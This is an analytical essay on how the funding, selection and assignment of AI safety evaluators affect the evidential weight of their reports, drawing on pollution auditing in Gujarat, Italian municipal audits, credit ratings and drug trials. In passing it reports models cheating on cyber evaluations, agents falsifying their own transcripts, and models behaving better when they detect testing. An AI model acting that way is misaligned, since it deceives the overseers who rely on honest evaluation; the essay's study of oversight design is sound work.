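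Secret items are also hard for anyone else to check. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It also disclosed the faulty router. If AISI had been less candid, readers might never have learned of either problem. *M-GATE* (2026), a translation and grammar benchmark, keeps its test set private, publishes only sample questions, and acknowledges that this makes its results harder to reproduce. For GSM1k, Zhang and colleagues promised to release the whole set by June 2025, or sooner if three unrelated open models reached 95%. A government could likewise commit to releasing retired items, except those that would help an attacker. It could also let another government's experts inspect the live ones.

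Another problem with a single official set is that evaluators who share it are more likely to make the same errors. If sharing it raised the correlation between their errors from 0.1 to 0.5, five evaluators would be equivalent to 1.7 independent ones instead of 3.6. Each score might be more accurate, but a wrong answer key would mislead all five evaluators.

Secrecy also doesn't ensure that a test measures the right thing. Dave and colleagues compared public and private benchmarks in a simulated market where AI companies competed for benchmark scores and customers. With private tests, scores came closer to customer satisfaction on most benchmarks but moved further away on a few. The simulation suggests that the gap may widen when a hidden test rewards a mix of skills that matches users' needs less well than the public one did. It can't predict what real companies would do, because the researchers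 chose the customers' needs and the scoring rules.

Test items become less useful over time even if they never leak. AISI's earlier range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a weakly defended company. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Zero Energy was meant to be far harder, but two models completed it the first time AISI tested them. Once every new model succeeds, a range can no longer show which is more dangerous. AISI has also published papers describing both ranges, and these may end up in future models' training data. A government that wants a useful secret set therefore has to keep paying for new items, and five months of work may yield only one round of testing.

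### The government's own independence

A government evaluator doesn't need a developer's fees, but it has political superiors who may care about the result. On 8 November 2026, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, cited two anonymous former government officials who said CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move there and answer to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. That report cited a White House official and a senior Commerce Department official, so the two accounts seem to rest on different sources.

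Critics told the Associated Press that the centre's findings could be altered or toned down in deference to the technology industry. Others thought closeness to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money. According to ABC News, the centre receives only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent leader. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and Congress began asking why in August.

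None of this proves that anyone has changed a test result, but pressure from a government that wants its AI companies to succeed would tend to produce the same reassuring errors as a developer's commercial interest. The pressure could go the other way when the model belongs to a foreign competitor. American findings that Chinese models are weak or unsafe may well be correct, and the joint test of Kimi K3 had a British partner, but readers have some reason to want a country with less at stake to check the test items and transcripts.

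AISI appears to be in a stronger position, with more money and a steady record of publication, including reports of its own failures. But it is part of a government that wants good relations with AI companies. In 2025 AISI announced a partnership with Google DeepMind that included shared data and joint publications, and described closer work with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere under wider agreements with the UK government. AISI can switch off developers' cyber filters because it is a trusted testing partner. A developer could withdraw that trust, and Britain, unlike the European Commission, has no power to demand access to a model. AISI therefore shares some of METR's reasons to stay on good terms with the companies it tests.

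### How far the errors separate

A government-held test set removes most of the error that comes from shared test items, if the developer has neither seen nor funded the items. If the government also runs the test, the developer no longer pays or chooses the evaluator. The assessors may still use the same prompting methods, recruit from the same small field and receive a model that the developer has prepared. A model that can detect when it is being tested may also do so when the test items are secret.

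In the illustrative model of five shared inputs, the likelihood ratio of two clear reports rises only from 3.3 to 3.8, even if the government also develops its own ways of prompting and marking. That is a small gain for an expensive programme, though the evaluator's chance of catching a capability that the developer missed doubles. New test items also make an alarm stronger evidence, because they rule out the explanation that the model had memorised the answers.

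The drawbacks of this design are political pressure, mistakes that outsiders can't see, and the risk that one official set will replace many different ones. Several governments could reduce all three by writing separate sets and comparing results only after each had reached its own conclusion. Joint tests like the one on Kimi K3 save scarce staff time and let each institute check the other's work, but they produce one assessment instead of two.

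## Evaluators assigned by someone other than the developer

Government institutes test only some models for some dangers, so private evaluators will do much of the remaining testing. Under both the European Code and the White House Accord, the developer chooses these evaluators. That choice makes a favorable report weaker evidence of safety, even if every available evaluator is competent and honest.

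Suppose a developer can try three of the evaluators in the worked example and publish one clear report. As with selective publication, the developer will get a clear report about two times in three even if the model has the dangerous capability, so the likelihood ratio falls from 3 to about 1.5. With five tries, it falls to 1.2. If a reader starts from even odds and also has the developer's own clear report, three tries should leave the reader 82% confident that the capability is absent, compared with 90% for one try.

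Before signing a contract, a developer can ask several evaluators how they would test the model and what result would alarm them, then hire the one that seems least likely to find a problem. Guaranteeing evaluators the right to publish would not prevent this, because the evaluators who were passed over have no report to publish.

Repeat business can produce the same bias even if no one intends it. Suppose half of new models have the capability, and half of all evaluators are careful, with the error rates of the worked example. The other half are lenient and miss the capability in 70% of the models that have it, instead of 30%. A developer keeps an evaluator that reports no capability and replaces one that raises an alarm with another chosen at random, perhaps sincerely believing the alarm was a mistake. Careful evaluators raise an alarm for about 40% of models and lenient ones for about 20%,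 so lenient evaluators last twice as long and eventually do two-thirds of the evaluations.

| How the developer gets its evaluator | Assessments done by lenient evaluators | Likelihood ratio of a clear report | Chance of catching a present capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| It deliberately picks a lenient one | 100% | 1.3 | 30% |
| It replaces its evaluator only after an alarm | 67% | 1.6 | 43% |
| Someone else draws from all evaluators | 50% | 1.8 | 50% |
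| Someone else draws from the careful half | 0% | 3 | 70% |

Random assignment provides an average evaluator, which is little use if the average is poor. In this example, excluding lenient evaluators from the draw helps more than introducing the draw did. The proportions are invented, but in general, assignment needs a way to maintain the quality of the pool.

### Four ways to limit the choice

Under the mildest restriction, a public body accredits a list of qualified evaluators, and the developer can hire any of them, including the most lenient. Rotation limits how long an evaluator may work for the same developer. This gives evaluators less hope of repeat business, but the developer still chooses the successor, and an evaluator known to be strict may find no new clients.

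A regulator can choose the evaluator, as the European Commission can under Article 92 of the EU AI Act. The regulator can match the evaluator's skills to the model, but its own preferences or political loyalties may influence the choice. Random assignment prevents both the developer and the regulator from picking a particular evaluator, though someone must still decide who enters the pool. Lawmakers can combine these rules, for example by requiring evaluators to be drawn at random from an accredited list and to serve a fixed term. Accreditation and rotation may not be enough if the company still chooses the evaluator, as pollution auditing in the Indian state of Gujarat shows.

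### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

From 1996, Gujarat required each of its more polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who measured pollutants in the plant's air and wastewater three times a year and reported to the state regulator. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify those that filed false reports. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row.

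The system still worked badly. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report that regulators, auditors and plants all considered the audits unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, would have cost about 40,000, so auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements.

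The researchers tested a different system with the regulator's help. They took all 473 plants subject to these private audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, and for 2009 and 2010 they put 233 under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. They randomly assigned an auditor to each plant under the new rules and paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the engineers' readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

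Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also visited a sample of the control plants without warning the auditors. At these plants, 73% of the auditors' readings for airborne particles were just below the legal limit, between 75% and 100% of it. Only 19% of the engineers' readings were in that range, and 59% were over the limit. The next table covers all the pollutants together.

| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Researchers assigned and paid the auditor |
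|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings within the limit | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Engineers' readings within the limit | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Excess, treated as false reports of compliance | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |
| Highest possible likelihood ratio of a report of compliance | 1.5 | 7 |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The last row is calculated from the others. Under the old rules, auditors must have passed at least 65% of the readings that were really over the limit, even if they never raised a false alarm, so a report of compliance was weak evidence. Under the new rules, that minimum was 14%. The true ratios were probably lower than these ceilings, since auditors presumably raised some false alarms.

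In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules, and they reported higher pollution at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them. The same firms were using the same equipment under different incentives, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the whole improvement.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution at the treated plants was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the control plants. Most of the fall was in water pollution. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. The share of readings within the limit barely rose. A few very dirty control plants also account for part of the estimated fall, which shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations when the top 1% of readings are capped.

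We can't tell from the experiment how much of this was due to random assignment, because the researchers introduced all the changes together. The sample was too small to test each change separately, and Duflo and colleagues doubted that some would work alone. If plants still chose their auditors, they could shop for a favourable one even if a central fund paid the fees. Without repeat visits, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor, and a fee below the cost of measurement would encourage auditors to guess.

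There are hints that accuracy pay and repeat visits also mattered, so it would be wrong to credit the whole 80% to assignment. Reported pollution at the treated plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations just as accuracy pay began. Auditors became more accurate at control plants after engineers had recently checked one of their clients.

The repeat visits were better at exposing dishonesty than technical error. The engineers used the same technology and procedures as the auditors, so a flaw in the method would have misled both. Plants also knew when their auditors were coming and could run their pollution controls harder that day. An AI model may similarly behave better when it detects that it is being tested.

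A second trial with many of the same plants raised the regulator's own inspections from two to four a year. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found no significant fall in pollution in the preliminary results, reported in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*. They suspected that there were too many steps between an inspection and any punishment. More assessments may therefore achieve little if nobody acts on them.

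India has since adopted part of the idea nationally. Its 2025 environmental audit rules provide for random assignment of auditors, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*. But Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that companies may also hire registered auditors to check their own compliance. Auditors who hope for that work have a reason to stay on good terms with the companies they inspect for the state.

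### Municipal auditors in Italy

An Italian reform comes closer to isolating the effect of assignment, because it did not change the rules on auditors' pay. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) studies the accountants who review municipal budgets. Before the reform, the council appointed an auditor for three years and could renew the appointment once. The mayor always had a majority on the council, so in practice the mayor chose the auditor.

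In August 2011, during the European debt crisis, the national government replaced this choice with a lottery. For each post, a computer draws three names from a list of accountants who have volunteered, and the council must appoint the first who is eligible and accepts. About 20% of those drawn first decline, most often because the municipality is far away. Auditors need more experience to enter the draw for larger municipalities.

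Each municipality switched when its existing auditor's term ended, between December 2012 and 2015. Those dates depended on old appointment calendars, so Vannutelli could compare municipalities that had switched with similar ones that had not yet. The analysis covers 5,603 municipalities from 2007 to 2015.

The lottery cut many of the ties between auditors and mayors. The share of auditors serving a second term in the same municipality fell from 57% to 1%, the share living in the municipality they audited from 31% to under 1%, and the share with the same surname as a local politician from 7% to 1%.

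Municipal finances also improved, with budget surpluses rising by 8% and debt repayments by 9%. Municipalities collected over 20% more property tax, mainly by taxing property that had previously escaped it rather than by raising rates, and they did not cut spending. The gains were larger where the last chosen auditor had been in a first term, and could still be reappointed, than where the auditor had been in a second and final term. This fits the idea that the prospect of reappointment makes auditors lenient, although Vannutelli calls the evidence only suggestive.

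These results are less direct than those from Gujarat because nobody repeated the Italian auditors' work. The study therefore shows better budgets rather than more accurate reports. Italian auditors also advise municipalities throughout the year, so some of the improvement may have come from better advice.

The lottery also brought almost 14,000 new auditors onto the list, about 60% of the total, and in small municipalities the gains came largely from these newcomers. But finances also improved in larger municipalities, which could draw only auditors with earlier municipal experience, so new people can't be the whole explanation. In a more recent summary of the study, Vannutelli reports that the effects increased with auditors' expertise and suggests a possible trade-off between avoiding bias and having an auditor who knows enough.

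Large municipalities disliked the reform and got part of it reversed. In December 2019, during negotiations over the national budget, they regained the right to appoint the head of their audit committee.

### The Franken amendment

American lawmakers considered a similar reform for credit ratings after the 2008 financial crisis. Banks that bundled mortgages and other loans into complex securities had chosen the agencies that rated those securities, and many with top ratings failed. In May 2010 Senator Al Franken proposed an amendment to take away that choice. The Congressional Record's *Restoring American Financial Stability Act of 2010* (2010) shows that the amendment required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, to set up a body that would assign an agency to produce each initial rating. HousingWire's *Dodd bill amendment will assign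 credit rating agencies deals* explains that the bank would submit its security to this body, which would pick an agency at random.

The idea stalled without anyone formally rejecting it. Congress weakened the provision before it became law, requiring the SEC to study the idea first and then letting it act as it saw fit (Carrier Management, 2013). The SEC's study, published in December 2012, compared three options, according to the law firm Orrick: an assignment system, changes to an existing SEC programme, and other ways of paying agencies. The study endorsed none of them. Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (2012) reported that SEC staff wanted more research before a decision. A round table of more than 25 experts followed in May 2013. The two senators were still asking the SEC to write rules that July, according to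 the Office of Senator Wicker's *Sens. Wicker, Franken Push SEC to Implement Credit Ratings Industry Reform*.

Opponents raised two objections that apply equally to AI. In a letter to the SEC, the Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, accepted that assignment would stop banks from shopping for ratings, but warned that the assigning body could have its own conflicts of interest. For example, its junior analysts might hope for better-paid jobs in the industry. The assigning body would also affect every rating, so its bias would spread further than any single bank's.

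The other objection was that rating agencies share beliefs. Howard Simons, a market strategist, argued that the agencies would always follow the herd and that a government board could not change this, International Business Times' *Senate Wall Street reform bill hits credit raters* reported. If every agency assumes that house prices cannot fall across the whole country at once, a rating from an agency chosen at random will rest on that assumption too.

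### Proposals for AI

Anthropic (2026) has suggested that evaluators could be assigned to AI developers. Its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of recommendations to governments published in June, would require developers to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator regularly. It warns that companies may seek out the least demanding evaluator. To prevent this, government agencies could rate evaluators on criteria set in advance, such as the rigour of their public reasoning. Highly rated evaluators "could be randomly assigned" to developers, particularly in high-stakes cases. Otherwise, developers would still choose their own evaluators, though one version of the plan would let an agency act if the evaluator was not sufficiently qualified or disinterested.

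Combining ratings with a draw makes sense, because drawing from a pool of weak evaluators produces weak evidence. But an evaluator can reason well in public and still miss what a model can do. The Gujarat researchers rated auditors' accuracy by remeasuring the same chimney or pipe. AI evaluations can't be checked that simply, but a rating agency could make test cases. It could train a model to hide a skill or an objective, as in the auditing game described earlier, and count how many evaluators find it. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar theoretical proposal, in which the person paying a monitor sometimes changes the facts to see whether the monitor reports the change.

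Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, the company still selects the outside reviewers of its risk reports. It must consult its board and get the approval of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect some of the company's directors. Reviewers must have experience with dangerous-capability tests and know how such tests can mislead. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individual reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the reviewers may not have family or romantic ties to its staff. The policy also warns against using a team whose income and standing depend wholly on continued work from Anthropic and its peers.

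These rules are sensible, and the last one directly addresses repeat business. The Trust can also block a poor candidate, but it will not get to consider a strict evaluator that Anthropic never proposes. A full review is compulsory only in some cases, such as when a heavily redacted report covers a model past Anthropic's threshold for automated research, or when the Trust asks for one.

The European Code also lets the developer appoint the evaluator, who must meet a test of independence, but no outside body has to approve the choice. Among the arrangements now in force, Article 92 comes closest to having someone other than the developer assign the evaluator, but the Commission has not yet used it.

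Nobody has shown that a frontier developer has shopped for a lenient evaluator. METR has criticised Anthropic's reports more than once and still works with the company. Duflo and colleagues note that auditors in a concentrated market have more reputation to lose, which may keep them honest even when their clients choose them. METR is probably in a similar position. But they add that American experience shows reputation is not enough without oversight. Reputation also protects readers less as more evaluators enter the market, because a new evaluator has little reputation to lose and badly needs clients.

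### Practical objections

The most serious difficulty is the shortage of evaluators. Italy had over 150,000 accountants authorised to do the work, and even the Gujarat experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year. For a specialised danger such as engineered viruses, an AI regulator might have only a few candidates, most of whom have already worked for the developer. Drawing lots among three such candidates would still prevent the developer from picking the most lenient, but the evaluator chosen would probably have past ties to the developer.

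The pool of evaluators might grow if assignment offered steady, well-paid work. More auditors volunteered in Gujarat than the experiment needed, and the Italian lottery attracted thousands of newcomers. But certified accountants could move into municipal auditing fairly easily, while someone who has never elicited a model's best performance may need a long time to learn how. Anthropic acknowledges in its framework that a mature field of independent evaluators does not yet exist, and recommends public or pooled money to develop one.

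Evaluators also have different skills. Irregular would be a poor choice to test a model's knowledge of virology, as would SecureBio to test its hacking. A regulator can solve this by holding a separate draw for each type of danger, as Italy does for municipalities of different sizes. However, dividing the pool leaves fewer evaluators in each draw, and if only one is left, the regulator is in effect appointing it.

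Security is another reason for caution, because an evaluator may need access to a model without safeguards or to weapons information that requires a government clearance. Anthropic's framework would require such evaluators to have security in proportion to the harm a leak could cause. Under random assignment, either everyone in the pool would have to meet that standard before the draw, or the test would have to wait for background checks. This favours a small pool of well-protected evaluators, which conflicts with the aim of attracting new ones.

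Developers will also want to refuse some evaluators, for instance one that works closely with a rival. That is reasonable if they must give a reason and someone else rules on it. A veto without those conditions would make the assessment weaker evidence. In the earlier example, where half of evaluators are lenient, a developer that could reject one name and draw again would get a lenient evaluator 75% of the time. A clear report would then have a likelihood ratio of 1.5, slightly worse than the 1.6 under ordinary repeat business.

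A newly assigned evaluator also has to learn how the developer works. METR needed three visits to OpenAI before it discovered that agents had falsified their own transcripts, and a different team on each visit might never have noticed. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's affairs. A fixed term that the developer cannot renew or cut short would preserve most of this knowledge without giving the evaluator hope of reappointment. The term should not be too long, because the evaluator might still grow attached to the developer's staff, and frontier models change so quickly that even a year would cover several of them.

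### Which shared errors assignment removes

Assignment removes one source of correlation, the developer's choice of evaluator. It also weakens financial pressure, because a lenient report no longer helps the evaluator win the next contract. But an evaluator that bills the developer still has a reason to please it. Personal ties may weaken too, as they did in Italy, though less in a field where most people know one another.

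Even when someone else assigns the evaluator, the developer still controls publication. A company that received an unfavourable report from its assigned evaluator could commission two more and publicise the more favourable one. If the assigning body announced each assignment before the work began, readers would at least know which report to look for and could ask about it if it never appeared.

Assigning evaluators does little about the five shared inputs. An assigned evaluator may still receive incomplete records, use a flawed public benchmark, prompt the model badly or fail to notice that the model has recognised the test. If all five inputs remain as strong as before, two clear reports have a likelihood ratio of 3.3 in the illustrative model, regardless of who picked the evaluators. Assignment could even make evaluators' methods more alike if they all adopt the ones that earn high ratings.

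An assigning body could do better than a random draw from the whole pool by considering how the developer ran its own tests. In the earlier example of models whose capabilities are easy or hard to bring out, two clear reports had a ratio of 6.2 when the evaluator's methods resembled the developer's, and 16.2 when the evaluator was strong where the developer was weak. If the pool is split evenly between the two kinds of evaluator, a random draw gives a ratio of 9. A developer that hires evaluators who think as it does will get 6.2, perhaps without realising it. A regulator that draws at random from only the evaluators with complementary methods can get 16.2 and still have no opportunity to choose a favourite.

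## Paying evaluators through a common pool

An evaluator chosen by lot may still bill the developer it assesses. Under a funding pool, several payers contribute money, and a body not controlled by any of the assessed developers uses it to pay evaluators. The researchers in Gujarat paid their auditors from a central pool, but they changed several other rules at the same time, so the case for pooling must rest mostly on other evidence.

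### What a payer's pressure does to a report

Suppose the evaluator in the worked example wants to keep its client, so 30% of the time it gives a clear report regardless of what it found. It then clears 93% of models without the capability (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9) and 51% of models with it (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3). The likelihood ratio of its clear report falls from 3 to about 1.8.

The evaluator's alarms are still as strong evidence as before. It has no motive to invent one, so it raises an alarm for 49% of models with the capability and 7% of models without it, which is still a ratio of 7 to 1. Readers should therefore discount reassurance from an evaluator that the developer pays, but not its alarms. The alarms will be rarer, though, because the evaluator now reports only 49% of the capabilities present, down from 70%.

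This kind of pressure makes the evaluator less accurate without linking its errors to the developer's. The evaluator gives in equally often whether the developer is right or wrong, so the ratios of their two clear reports still multiply, to about 5.5 instead of 9. Errors become linked when one payer influences several evaluators at once. If a developer hires three evaluators and all three give in on the same 30% of models, perhaps those whose release matters most to the company, three clear reports have a ratio of only 2.5, compared with 27 without pressure.

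### Who pays now

Developers still do most of the testing they publish. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* tried to trace every evaluation cited in 75 system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 it could trace, 68% were internal. A few outside evaluators appeared repeatedly in different developers' system cards, and some received money from developers they helped to evaluate. The funding came from a small set of foundations, companies and governments, and was more concentrated than chance would explain. The study counts citations, so a brief test counts as much as a month-long investigation, and it can include only the funding that organisations disclose.

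On 18 September 2026 Anthropic announced the largest known contract, under which Accenture will test Anthropic's models and safeguards and assess the models' alignment. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluations. Anthropic acknowledged that there was "no settled system for funding independent evaluation". It is paying for the work directly, but said that the money should come from pooled or government sources. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), neither source exists yet.

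The fee is only one of Accenture's interests in Anthropic's success. In December 2025 the two companies formed a joint business group to bring Claude to corporate customers, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it (Anthropic, 2025). Stanciuc adds that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. If Accenture's evaluators found a serious fault in Claude, their colleagues would have a harder time selling it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on an expert workshop, calls it an obvious caveat that an organisation should not both provide services to developers and later audit them. Paying Accenture from a pool would remove the evaluation fee as a source of pressure, but leave the business group in place.

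Accenture is also large enough to survive losing Anthropic's fees, whereas a small evaluator might have to close. That gives some protection, but the 2001 collapse of the energy company Enron is a reason not to rely on it. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions from it in consulting fees and overlooked signs of fraud. Enron supplied only a small fraction of Andersen's revenue, but the partners who handled the account had much more to lose than the firm as a whole did.

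Evaluators that refuse developers' money need other funders. METR depends on donations from many sources. It cannot accept any made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction, so a developer's staff cannot give METR money that it would refuse from the company. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on methods for assessing loss of control.

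Other nonprofits rely more heavily on one donor. Epoch AI's *Funders* page shows that Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, gave Epoch more than $34 million between March 2025 and October 2026, including a $22.7 million grant for general support. Epoch doesn't need to please a developer to keep that money, but it would have trouble replacing the donor.

Private donors pay for some of the work that governments use. Founders Pledge, a charity that directs entrepreneurs' donations, describes grants for tests of whether models manipulate people. Two nonprofits, FAR.AI and Apart Research, were preparing these tests for the European AI Office before its enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. Apart received $200,000 for a six-month project. A regulator that is independent of developers may therefore still depend on a foundation's priorities for its tests.

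### Bond ratings and drug trials

Credit rating agencies once sold their ratings to investors, who used them to decide which bonds were safe. Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses the gap between those dates as a natural experiment. It compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, so differences between companies' finances could not explain differences between the agencies' ratings.

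While investors paid S&P and issuers paid Moody's, S&P gave lower ratings on average. After S&P started charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase occurred only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, either because S&P could expect higher fees or because the bonds were of lower quality. A general change of opinion at S&P would not easily explain that pattern.

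The study measures how generous the ratings were, not how accurate they were, and S&P may have been too harsh before 1974. But the change should worry anyone who treats agreement as confirmation. An investor who saw the two agencies agree more closely in 1975 might have concluded that the ratings had become more trustworthy, when in fact both agencies were now paid by the same kind of client.

Drug trials suggest that a payer can influence results without making the methods look worse. The Cochrane review *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) covered 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies reported favourable results for the sponsor's product 27% more often than other studies, and favourable conclusions 34% more often. The sponsored studies' conclusions were also less likely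 to match their results.

The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on standard checks of method, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who receives which treatment. Lundh and colleagues concluded that the bias comes from something these checks don't measure. A sponsor might, for example, compare its drug with a weak dose of a rival's, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. Companies may also sponsor more trials of drugs that are likely to work, which would explain part of the difference without bias.

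An AI evaluator could produce a misleading report in much the same way, by running its tests correctly but agreeing to leave out the most worrying ones or to allow the model too few attempts. A reviewer who checked only whether the evaluator had followed its own procedure would find nothing wrong. We can't infer from the bond and drug cases how large the effect is in AI testing, and the 30% in the example above is invented. But those cases make it unlikely that professional standards reduce the effect to zero.

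### Who pays in and who hands the money out

Koivula and Tlaie propose an AI Assessment Fund. Each developer would contribute the same share of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, for instance 0.05%. They estimate that at that rate a leading company would pay between $10 million and $50 million, similar to what a large American company pays for its financial audit. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. Assessors would move to a different developer after a set period and would have a protected channel for reporting interference.

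The common pool is modeled on Germany's TÜV inspection associations, which began when more than 20 entrepreneurs set up a body to inspect and insure steam boilers after one exploded in a brewery in 1865. Those entrepreneurs were themselves in danger if their boilers exploded. An AI developer may bear only a small part of the damage if its model helps a stranger build a weapon, so it has less reason to pay for a strict inspector.

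The fund would also start out closer to industry than its rules suggest. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are developers, to bring together the founding contributors and supply the first money. The nonprofit's formal independence might mean little if it had to persuade the same companies to contribute again each year. A law making the contributions compulsory could solve this.

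American financial auditing has such a levy, but it pays for inspections of auditors, not for audits. After Enron's collapse, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. Listed companies pay most of its costs, roughly in proportion to their market value, and brokers and dealers pay the rest. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves the budget. An auditor may not sign a clean opinion for a company whose payment is overdue, so a company can't withhold payment over an inspection it dislikes. Listed companies still hire and pay their own auditors.

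Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI, with power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also list other possible payers, including insurers, business customers and pools run by regulators, but endorse none of them because there is little evidence about which works. They find insurers promising because an insurer loses money if it misjudges a risk. But an insurer's losses are capped at what the policy covers, so it has less reason to care about the extreme risks that frontier evaluators mostly study.

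| Design | Who pays in | Who allocates the money | Can a payer withdraw? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contract | The developer | The developer | Yes, by not renewing |
| AI Assessment Fund | Developers, with some philanthropic money | An independent nonprofit | Yes, unless a law compels payment |
| PCAOB levy | Listed companies, brokers and dealers | The board, which employs its own inspectors | No, but Congress can end the levy |
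| Government grants | Taxpayers | A ministry or agency | The government can cut the budget |
| Philanthropy | Foundations and individuals | The donors, or a fund they trust | Yes, when a grant ends |

A compulsory levy best protects evaluators against an unhappy developer, but a legislature can still remove it. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to close the PCAOB and move its duties to the Securities and Exchange Commission, though the provision did not become law. Legislatures can also cut government grants, which usually need new approval with each budget.

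Even a compulsory levy can leave the allocator dependent on its biggest payer. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American banks paid fees to their regulators and could sometimes choose their regulator. Senate investigators reported in 2011 that the savings bank Washington Mutual had supplied 12% to 15% of the Office of Thrift Supervision's revenue. The office was slow to act against the bank before it failed. An AI fund with only six contributors would get at least a sixth of its money from the largest. Developers should therefore not be able to switch to a rival fund, and the allocator needs enough reserves to survive losing a major contributor.

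### One payer for every evaluator

If one pool pays every evaluator, they all depend on the same allocator. The allocator might avoid funding evaluators whose findings embarrass the pool's contributors, or it might want to avoid controversy in the year before it asks a government for more money. Evaluators would notice, and several might soften their reports at the same time.

The next table applies the earlier calculation to three evaluators whose errors are otherwise independent. Pressure from the pool is assumed to affect 10% of cases, compared with 30% for pressure from a developer.

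| Who pays the three evaluators | Likelihood ratio of one clear report | Likelihood ratio of three clear reports |
|---|---|---|
| Any payer, with no pressure | 3 | 27 |
| One developer, with all three giving in on the same 30% of models | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| One pool, with all three giving in on the same 10% | 2.5 | 6.1 |
| Three unconnected payers, each evaluator giving in on 30% independently | 1.8 | 6.1 |
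| Three unconnected payers, each evaluator giving in on 10% independently | 2.5 | 15 |

The pool is clearly better than having one developer pay all three evaluators. But three clear reports from pool-funded evaluators are worth no more than three from evaluators whose separate payers each cause three times as much pressure. With five evaluators, the pool's ratio hardly changes, at 6.2, because the main remaining danger is that the pool has influenced all of them. The ratio for separate payers at 30% rises to 20.

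An allocator could instead favor alarming findings, for example if it believed they would help it raise money. If the evaluator in the worked example raised an alarm 30% of the time regardless of what it found, the ratio for its clear reports would stay at 3, but the ratio for its alarms would drop from 7 to about 2.1. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that disclosure and recusal can manage financial conflicts, but that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain.

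A pool can also make evaluators' methods more alike. Koivula and Tlaie's fund would define a set of approved evaluation methods, which could change over time. That would help exclude careless work, but evaluators who need the fund's money would have little reason to try a method outside the set. A weakness in an approved way of prompting models could then affect every assessment the fund pays for. The fund could reserve part of its budget for unapproved methods, or pay two evaluators to test the same model in different ways.

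Several smaller pools would be safer than one large pool, provided their money came from different sources. A levy, a government grant programme and a group of foundations could each pay for one assessment of an important model. Three foundations that follow the same adviser would offer much less protection. The concentration of today's funders therefore matters, even though most of them are not developers.

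### The case for direct payment

Developers can pay far more than anyone else has offered. Anthropic's planned investment averages at least $200 million a year, about four times the most that Koivula and Tlaie's formula would have raised from a single company. It is also more than twice the £66 million a year that Brundage and colleagues give for the UK AI Security Institute. Much of the money may go to training staff and building tools rather than to fees, but evaluators need trained staff and tools too. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, writes that METR competes directly with frontier companies for talent. A small pool might support independent evaluators who can't afford the expertise they need. In the worked example, a fully independent evaluator that misses 70% of the capabilities that are present has a clear-report ratio of only 1.3, worse than the 1.8 of the competent evaluator under pressure.

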